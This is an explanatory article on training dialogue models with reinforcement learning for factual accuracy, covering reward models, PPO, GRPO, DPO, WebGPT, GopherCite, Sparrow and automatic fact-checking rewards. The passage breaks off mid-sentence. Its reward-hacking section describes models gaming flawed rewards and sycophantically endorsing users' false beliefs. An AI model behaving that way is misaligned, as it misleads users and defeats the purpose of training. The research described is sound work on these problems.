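# Reinforcement learning for factual grounding and conversational goals in language models

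## How reinforcement learning changes what a dialogue model says

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of conversational language models apply it after a model has learned to write from a very large body of text. The model answers users' questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to give high-reward answers more often. What the model tells people depends heavily on what the reward measures. It may measure how much people like an answer, whether its claims are true, whether a source supports them, or whether the user achieved their goal.

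A user might ask a dialogue model, "Jacob Zuma was still president of South Africa in 2020, wasn't he?" The model could say no, explain that Cyril Ramaphosa had taken over in February 2018, and link to a government page with the date. It could instead agree in a friendly, well-written reply that adds a few sentences about Zuma's time in office, but its answer would be false. Or it could say "I don't know", which contains no error but doesn't answer the question. A reward for truthfulness has to rank the correct answer above the false one, and its designers also have to decide how much to reward an honest "I don't know".

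An answer is factual if its claims are true, and grounded if a given document or cited source supports them. An encyclopedia printed in 2016 supports the claim that Zuma is president, so an answer about 2020 copied from it would be grounded but false. A hallucination is a false or unsupported claim stated as fact. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) makes the common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the user's prompt or the material supplied with it, and extrinsic ones, which have no basis in the model's training data. Conversational goals are separate from factuality and groundedness, because users may need different answers even when the same facts are true. A user filling in a form may need only a name, while one preparing a lesson may need the whole story of the handover.

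### From predicting text to answering questions

A dialogue model begins as a pretrained model, which is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. The pretrained model has learned many facts but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, but then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

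Part of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. The standard recipe from InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, uses about 10,000 such examples. But good answers are expensive to write, and they don't show the model what to avoid.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model's own answers become the training material. Researchers call the model at this point the policy, written $\pi$, because it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every answer $y$ it could give to a prompt $x$. Training repeats a short cycle: draw a prompt, let the policy write one or more answers, score them, and change the policy's weights $\theta$. In its simplest form the change is

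$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes answer $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer scored than expected, so a positive $A$ makes the answer more likely and a negative $A$ makes it less likely. Whether an answer is true affects the update only through its score. Training doesn't directly reinforce an answer that is never sampled, however good it would have been.

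The usual reinforcement learning setup treats each prompt as independent and each complete answer as a single action, so it ignores how an answer affects what the user writes next. This simplification suits factual questions but fits conversational goals badly, because a clarifying question that helps two turns later looks like a failure to answer when it is scored alone.

### From preferences to a reward model

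In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices, and the reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, so one ranking gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

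To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when the rejected answer does, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong.

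The predicted choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding ten to every score changes none of these predictions, so no score marks the boundary between false and true answers. When both answers in a pair are false, one is still chosen over the other.

Another difficulty is that a preference label records which answer a rater chose but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, includes a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of several language models. The user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and recommended checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct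 but also longer, more polite and more cautious. A reward model has to infer from many such pairs which of these features led to the preference, and it is not guaranteed to learn to favour correctness.

### Scores without human raters

Automated feedback replaces the human rater with a program, a fact-checker or another language model. A program is enough when an answer can be checked against a known result, as in arithmetic, and training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Open-ended questions need a more flexible grader, such as an LLM judge, which is a language model that receives the question, one or more answers and grading instructions, and returns a score or a preference. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early large-scale use of this idea, had a model choose between answers using written principles, one of which concerned truthfulness. Judges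 may also grade against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to a specific question should contain.

Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low price. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a frontier model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. For example, models used as judges tend to prefer their own writing. Bias is more dangerous in training because random errors partly cancel over many examples, while a consistent error pushes the policy the same way every time.

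A judge model that doesn't consult documents can also make the same factual errors as the policy. Fact-checkers reduce this problem by retrieving documents. In Chen and colleagues' system, a search step finds passages relevant to the answer, and a language model compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. On the question about Zuma, the Ramaphosa answer would get 1 and the friendly yes would get 0. "I don't know" would also get 1, because it doesn't contradict any passage.

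### The penalty for drifting away

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. If the policy pursues the score without limit, it can wander into text that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The full objective is

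$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of drift. A small $\beta$ means strong optimisation pressure, which researchers write as $1/\beta$.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

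The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The objective is the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ turns it into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

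For example, a starting model might give the Ramaphosa answer with probability 0.3, the friendly yes with 0.6 and "I don't know" with 0.1. The fact-checker would score these answers 1, 0 and 1, respectively. With $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by $e^2$, about 7.4, before rescaling.

| Policy | Ramaphosa | Friendly yes | "I don't know" | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
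|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| No false answers | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Eliminating the false answer would earn the full reward, but at this $\beta$ the added divergence penalty would exceed the added reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum would give the friendly yes a probability below one in 10,000. The Ramaphosa answer remains exactly three times as likely as "I don't know" at every $\beta$, because the two earn the same reward. In this ideal solution, the reward removes errors but does not change the starting model's balance between answering and abstaining.

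### PPO, GRPO and DPO

No one can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Training algorithms either move toward $\pi^*$ in small steps or avoid computing the sum.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the usual choice when ChatGPT appeared. It takes several update steps on each batch of answers, during which the policy moves away from the version that generated them. PPO measures this change with the ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one, and maximises $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$, where $A$ is the token's advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely than when the policy sampled it. To estimate each token's advantage, PPO trains a value model that predicts the remaining reward.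 This adds a fourth large network to the policy, reference model and reward model, which makes PPO computationally demanding.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

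Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about Zuma: the Ramaphosa answer, the friendly yes, a longer version of the friendly yes, and "I don't know". The fact-checker's rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the Ramaphosa answer and "I don't know" more likely and both false answers less likely. It keeps PPO's clipping and normally subtracts the KL penalty directly in the training loss.

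Because each answer is scored against the others in its group, every advantage is zero when all four earn the same reward. The model then learns nothing from that prompt, so many developers filter out questions that it always or never gets right. When only one of the four succeeds, its advantage rises to about +1.7. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of related training methods, counts this as a weakness because a single score cannot show which tokens deserve the credit. For example, one wrong date in a long biography also makes the correct sentences around it less likely.

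Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of better and worse answers, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It turns the closed-form solution around. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for answer $y$ and the reference model's. At the optimum the reward equals $\beta h(y)$ plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the two models' probabilities:

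$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. DPO is cheap and easy to run, but it widens only the gap between the two. The probability of the chosen answer can fall too, provided that the rejected one falls further, and the freed probability may go to answers that appear nowhere in the data. Lambert offers this as one possible reason why methods that sample fresh answers often do better.

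### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without serving its intended purpose. Suppose a reward model trained on many pairs like the PRISM example has learned to give extra points for a closing reminder to check the latest sources. The policy can then raise its scores by adding the reminder to every answer, including false ones, without making its answers any truer.

The closed-form solution shows how a rare flaw can become common. If one answer in a thousand from the starting model has a feature that the reward model overrates by five points, all else being equal, the optimal policy would produce such answers 13% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy is optimized more strongly for the same flawed reward and would produce them 96% of the time.

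Lambert's examples of reward hacking include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, so testing it on them with the same reward model will not reveal the problem. Human approval can be exploited in the same way, as when a model endorses a user's false belief, which is called sycophancy. Optimising harder for an imperfect reward often improves answers at first and then makes them worse.

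Concern about reward hacking has shaped the choice of rewards. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with simple rules for accuracy and format instead of a neural reward model, which it wrote "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). Such rules suit mathematics, but no simple rule can check a paragraph about South African politics, so rewards for factual answers still depend on fallible models at some stage.

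### Training methods in 2026

Developers now combine these methods, though the leading closed laboratories do not publish their full recipes. Among open models, Lambert describes a shift towards training several specialists, each with its own fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning, and then merging their skills into a final model through on-policy distillation. The final model (the student) writes an answer, and a specialist (the teacher) computes the probability it would have given to each token. Training then raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigned a higher probability than the student did. The student thus gets a signal at every token instead of one score per answer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine specialists in this way, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

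Distillation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning on open questions. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), only the teacher is given the rubric for each question. The student first learns from the teacher's token probabilities until progress levels off. It is then trained with GRPO, using an LLM judge that grades each answer against the rubric and combines the weighted judgements into one reward.

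The KL penalty remains standard where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. Many developers have dropped it for reasoning tasks, where checkable rewards are harder to exploit and the model needs to be able to change a lot over a long training run. Fact-checking rewards fall somewhere between the two, and Chen and colleagues kept a small penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter version. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy at these values would give a false answer almost no probability, though actual training ends well before that point. As a further safeguard, Chen and colleagues stopped a run if performance on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

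## Human ratings of answers shown with their evidence

In the PRISM example, the rater who compared two answers about South Africa's president saw no sources, and had to know the answer already, look it up or go by the tone of the replies. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind built three systems, WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow, that made rating easier by attaching evidence from the web to their answers. A rater shown a passage from a government page could see that Ramaphosa took office in February 2018 without looking it up.

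When raters see an answer with its evidence, they judge whether a passage supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues argued in *WebGPT* (2021) that this makes labels more accurate, because claims can be technical, vague or subjective, and checking them from scratch often takes expertise. They also expected raters to agree more often, since developers can write a clear procedure for comparing a claim with a passage. Their raters accepted a claim if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge.

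### WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that used a text-based web browser. It searched Bing, followed links, scrolled and quoted passages, then wrote a paragraph-length answer from those passages. Nakano and colleagues first trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations, mostly on questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question, each shown with its references, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and for best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the demonstration-trained model 68% of the time. Against the same baseline, they preferred the PPO-trained model's answers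 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the final system used best-of-64 without reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

DeepMind's GopherCite used a single quotation as evidence for each answer. It searched Google for the user's question, read the resulting pages and wrote a short answer followed by the quote, which a constraint on its output forced to match the page word for word. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had raters compare two such answers at a time and trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, the reward model was given the question, the answer and the quote, but not the rest of the page. The researchers used its scores for reinforcement learning,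 for best-of-N selection and for deciding when to reply "I don't know" because even the best answer scored too low. Raters judged GopherCite's answers good on 80% of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, and on 67% of a set from ELI5. When GopherCite declined the third of questions on which its answers scored lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

An answer counted as good if it was both plausible and supported, a measure that DeepMind used again for Sparrow. Plausible meant that the answer was a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. Supported meant that the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to withhold this label if they needed more information or knew that the answer was false. An answer could get one label without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied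 that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page that used almost the same words. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible because it didn't explain why the seeds are there.

Reinforcement learning helped GopherCite most when it wrote only one answer per question. The share of good answers then rose from 50% to 61% on the Google questions. With 64 answers to choose from, the version without reinforcement learning did better on those questions, at 80% compared with 75%, but the version with reinforcement learning still did better on the ELI5 questions. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning made the sampled answers more alike, so best-of-N selection had less variety to choose from.

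### Four-way comparisons in Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (DeepMind, 2022) describes Sparrow, which held conversations and could handle follow-up questions, whereas WebGPT and GopherCite answered isolated questions. Sparrow was a version of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. At each turn, it could reply directly or write a Google search query. If it searched, it received up to 500 characters of a web page and replied using that excerpt, which the user also saw.

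Raters read the conversation so far and chose the best of several next replies. They usually saw four, two with search results and two without. Their choices therefore also showed whether evidence was useful at that point, since a quotation helps answer a question about the radius of the Earth but not "How are you?" DeepMind collected about 50,000 comparisons for Sparrow, about 32,000 of them four-way, and added 23,000 from GopherCite.

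The developers split each choice into pairs of the chosen reply and one rejected reply, and added a distractor from an unrelated conversation. The preference reward model then learned scores $r_i$ that made the chosen reply $b$ likely under an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}.$$

Like the two-answer version, this formula cannot represent cases where every reply is poor, so Sparrow's developers let raters mark all the replies as bad. When they did, training treated an imaginary reply with a score of zero as the winner. A separate term kept the average score near zero, so training pushed replies that raters found unacceptable below average even if the other replies were worse. The reward model also learned to predict whether raters would call a sourced answer plausible and supported.

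### A reward model that reads the rules

DeepMind also asked raters about specific faults, which a preference alone does not identify. It wrote 23 rules for Sparrow. Some concerned helpfulness, such as staying on topic, and others concerned harm, such as avoiding insults and threats. Several concerned truthfulness and required Sparrow to make only plausible statements, endorse no conspiracy theories, give no medical advice and never pretend to have a body or a human life history. To find violations, raters received one rule and tried to lead the model into breaking it, a method called adversarial probing. Raters then judged whether it had. This produced 14,576 conversations.

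DeepMind trained a rule-conditional reward model on these judgements. The model takes a conversation and the wording of a rule as input, and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule. One model can therefore score a reply on all 23 rules.

DeepMind compared this approach with a single classifier for harm in general, using 538 conversations that raters had checked against every rule. Both models had to predict whether a conversation broke any rule. The rule-conditional model's score for a conversation was the highest violation probability it gave for any one rule. It reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the general classifier, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen violating conversation as more suspect than a randomly chosen compliant one. With half the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. The comparison is imperfect because the general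 classifier also had a different output layer and the test set held only about 160 conversations. But human raters also agreed more when they judged specific harms than when they judged whether a conversation was harmful in general, scoring 0.53 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

The general rule was still useful for finding harms that no specific rule covered. Raters who probed it found such harms in at least 19 of 566 conversations, and all of them involved misinformation or hazardous information.

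### The combined reward and self-play

For each of Sparrow's replies, reinforcement learning used the reward

$$R = \tilde r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde c_i - \text{penalties},$$

where $r$ is the preference score and $c_i$ the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The tildes mean that the developers rescaled both kinds of score by their running mean and standard deviation, since otherwise the one with the larger range would dominate. The penalties were small for each extra token and large for a badly formatted reply. The preference part came from two reward models, one of which had learned only from replies without evidence. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.2.

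Both parts of the reward were necessary. In an experiment with a smaller 3-billion-parameter model, training for preference alone raised the rate of predicted rule violations, while training on the rules alone made replies less attractive. Training on both did well on both measures. One likely cause of the rise in violations is that many of the raters who supplied preferences had never worked on the rule tasks, so they may have chosen rule-breaking replies without noticing.

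Some of the training conversations came from self-play, in which the policy wrote the user's turns as well as its own. Its prompt for the user's role described a deeply curious person who asks natural follow-up questions. The policy wrote one turn at a time, received a reward for that turn, and could continue the same conversation in a later training step. User turns and search queries earned only a preference score. A search query got no credit for the answer it led to, so a query that looked sensible could score as well as one that found the right page. DeepMind also started some conversations with questions that a language model had written to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by listing medical or legal questions to ask an AI.

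When Sparrow talked to people, it used best-of-8 selection. It wrote four replies without evidence and four based on different search results, and showed the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average preference score of a fixed baseline model. The first factor is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer the reply to an average baseline reply, and the other is the geometric mean of the rule scores.

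A single likely violation lowers the geometric mean fairly little. Suppose a dull reply has an average preference score and is certain to follow all 23 rules. Its value is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A livelier reply scores two points higher on preference but has only a 1% chance of following one rule, and is certain to follow the other 22. Its value is 0.88 × 0.82 = 0.72, so Sparrow would show the livelier reply.

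### How well Sparrow's evidence held up

Raters judged Sparrow's sourced answers plausible and supported 78% of the time. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* compares this rate with those of several simpler versions of the same model. "Prompted" means Chinchilla received instructions and example conversations but no further training. The last column covers turns where raters thought evidence was necessary.

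| System | Plausible and supported | Sourced answers rated | Turns with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, always searches | 61% | 1,983 | 100% |
| Prompted, best of 8 | 71% | 345 | 88% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 8 | 76% | 364 | 91% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 2 | 68% | 297 | 87% |
| Sparrow (reinforcement learning, best of 8) | 78% | 220 | 84% |

Most of the 17-point gain over the prompted model that always searched did not require reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning with best-of-8 selection came within two points of Sparrow, and that gap could easily be due to chance because so few answers were rated. Sparrow also gave evidence on somewhat fewer of the turns that needed it, and the 78% counts only the turns where it gave evidence.

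On 121 ELI5 questions, a version of Sparrow that always searched gave plausible and supported answers 54% of the time, compared with 59% for GopherCite, a difference well within the margin of error. Raters still preferred Sparrow's answers to GopherCite's 63% of the time, so their preferences evidently depended on more than how well the evidence supported the answer.

DeepMind ran a small test of how often Sparrow was right. Raters asked factual questions and follow-ups in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a prompted model that never searched. Some of Sparrow's developers then checked the claims against outside sources.

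| Rating of the answer | Prompted, never searches | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| True or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| True | 44% | 63% |

This is the most direct evidence on truth in the three projects, but it is limited. The developers were grading their own system, left out answers they were unsure about and did not consider whether an answer was helpful. The raters had not been trying to get wrong answers from Sparrow, and the developers remark that these aren't hard to find if someone looks for them. Because the baseline had no access to search, the test also can't separate the benefit of reading web pages from the benefit of training. The people who held the conversations called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy 69% of the time, compared with 54% for the baseline.

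Adversarial probing covered 18 of the 23 rules, and Sparrow broke the targeted rule 8% of the time. It improved on the baselines for most rules, but not for those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on some of these rules to protect raters from distressing material.

### Supported answers that are false or harmful

Search made some of these violations worse. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to back up medical or financial advice, and it could find support for stereotypes on forums. A reply that recommends a drug to a user may be plausible and fully supported by the quoted page but still break the rule against medical advice. A rater who checks only whether the page supports the reply will approve it.

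Menick and colleagues compared how often GopherCite's answers were supported with how often they were true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of the answers plausible and supported. When other raters compared the same answers with a list of correct and incorrect ones, only 22% were both truthful and informative, about the same as for the original model without citations. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that firemen burn them, citing the plot of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

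Raters' comments showed that they knew these answers weren't literally true. The format encouraged such errors because every answer needed a quotation, and few web pages say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. Many other negative claims are also hard to support with a quotation. To support the claim that no US president was an AI researcher, a model would have to quote every president's occupation.

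WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to use reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their instructions to raters. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the models and rating procedures differed, but they suggest that raters should judge the source as well as the quotation. Even so, WebGPT sometimes quoted very unreliable pages, as in one answer claiming that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

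Evidence from a reliable source can still mislead, because the model chooses what the rater sees and the reward favours evidence that raters find convincing over evidence that fairly represents what is known. A study can seem decisive to someone who has not heard of the failed attempts to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. If a user asks whether Jacob Zuma was still president in 2020, such a model might search for pages about his presidency and quote an accurate article from 2016. The rater would see a respectable source and no sign that Zuma had since left office. Both teams suggested debate as a remedy, with a second model searching for evidence against the answer.

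Citations also make mistakes more persuasive. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, which could lead users to rely on them too much.

Training on human preferences changed Sparrow's behaviour in a way that no single rating would reveal. DeepMind tested it on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions are deliberately ambiguous. A passage might mention a grandfather and a grandson, for example, and ask which of them had trouble with a phone, without giving any clue. The correct answer is that no one can tell. The bias score for such questions is

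$$s_{\text{ambig}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left(\frac{2M_{\text{SR}}}{M_{\text{SR}}+M_{\text{SC}}} - 1\right),$$

where $M_{\text{SR}}$ counts answers that reinforce a stereotype and $M_{\text{SC}}$ those that challenge one. Zero means no bias, and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer.

Reinforcement learning raised this bias score from 0.05 to 0.10. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65% because the trained model was much less willing to say "I don't know". Dividing each bias score by its error rate gives about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after, so on these rounded averages the model's guesses leaned no further towards stereotypes than before. The score rose because the model guessed nearly three times as often and its guesses still leaned towards stereotypes. Raters who compare replies one by one may well prefer a definite answer each time, and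 a reward model trained on their choices will then discourage abstention in general.

### Why automated checkers took over

Automated checkers have since taken over much of the judging of evidence. Human judgements are slow and expensive even when the sources are on the screen. A single WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes, so the full set of some 21,500 took roughly 3,600 hours, mostly from people with university degrees. The ratings were still noisy, with two WebGPT raters agreeing 73% of the time and Sparrow's raters agreeing on the best of three replies 67% of the time. Nakano and colleagues also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, which matter most once a model has stopped making obvious errors.

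The ratings also go out of date as the policy changes, so developers have to collect new ones. GopherCite's developers went through the cycle of rating and retraining six times. An automatic fact-checker can check every new answer during training, and it is cheap enough to use on long answers with dozens of claims. If it retrieves its own passages, as Chen and colleagues' checker does, the policy no longer selects the evidence used to judge its answers.

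## Automatic fact-checking as the reward for long answers

Long answers often mix true and false claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FActScore* (2023) that about 40% of sentences in biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT contained both. A single verdict of true or false would hide this mix, so most automatic checkers split an answer into separate claims. They look for documents about each claim, judge whether the documents support it, and report the share of supported claims. Researchers built these checkers to compare finished models, but soon began to use the scores as training rewards.

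### How a checker scores an answer

Suppose a model writes, "Cyril Ramaphosa succeeded Jacob Zuma as president in February 2018 and left office in 2020." To compute a FActScore, a language model first splits the sentence into atomic facts, each containing one piece of information: Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma as president, this happened in February 2018, and Ramaphosa left office in 2020. A search step then finds Wikipedia passages about each fact, and a second language model decides whether the passages make it true or false. Wikipedia supports two of the three facts, so the score is 2/3. In general, an answer $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$ scores

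$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by the knowledge source}].$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts where it does not abstain. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, because a typical one contained 26 to 41 facts. The best automatic variants came within two percentage points of the human scores for the three commercial systems Min and colleagues tested.

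Biographies suit this method because nearly everything in them can be looked up. Other answers contain advice, opinions and comparisons, such as that a plant pigment is "like a superhero cape". *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extraction model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "he" with a name. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a verifier model judges the claim from the titles and snippets of up to ten results.

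VeriScore also takes account of how much an answer covers. If an answer makes $n$ claims and the search results support $S$ of them, its precision is $P = S/n$ and its recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$. The constant $K$ is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to that kind of question. The score combines the two:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With $K = 25$, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and a score of 0.67. An answer consisting of one supported claim has perfect precision but scores only 0.08.

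### Preference pairs from a fact-checker

The first factuality training with these checkers used DPO, because a developer could score the answers once and store them. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt, computed their FActScores, and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The prompts covered only 296 people and 150 medical conditions. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model had an error rate 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences.

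Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims without documents. They turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. Training on these scores also reduced errors, but only training with FActScore produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones on both tasks.

The preferred answers do not help if they contain facts that the model doesn't know. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this with biographies written by a pretrained Llama-2 model, which had a FActScore of 39.1%. DPO on pairs of the model's own biographies raised the score to 41.6%. With access to retrieved documents, the pretrained model scored 55.4%. But DPO with these biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers lowered the score to 23.5%. The researchers suggest that the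 model had learned to write as if it had information that it lacked.

Lin and colleagues then built this lesson into general training. They trained on the model's own answers for requests that called for facts, and on human-written ones for requests such as stories. For the factual requests, they also selected additional preference pairs using a factuality reward, separate from the reward for following instructions. The resulting model scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than the same model with standard training, and a judge preferred its answers to general requests 51.2% of the time. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) used yes-or-no factuality labels to correct ordinary preference data, in which the preferred answer may be the less factual one.

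### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

In online reinforcement learning, the checker has to score answers that the current policy has just written. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with GRPO in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. (They are a different team from Chen, Asai and colleagues, who developed the binary reward described earlier.) The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The Meta team cut this to less than five seconds by running its searches and model calls in parallel.

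Their motive was that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, made more unsupported claims than similar models without this training. Across six sets of questions calling for long answers, the checker found support for 45% of the claims by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, compared with 55% for its non-reasoning counterpart V3. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspected that training had concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected factuality. They proposed the reward

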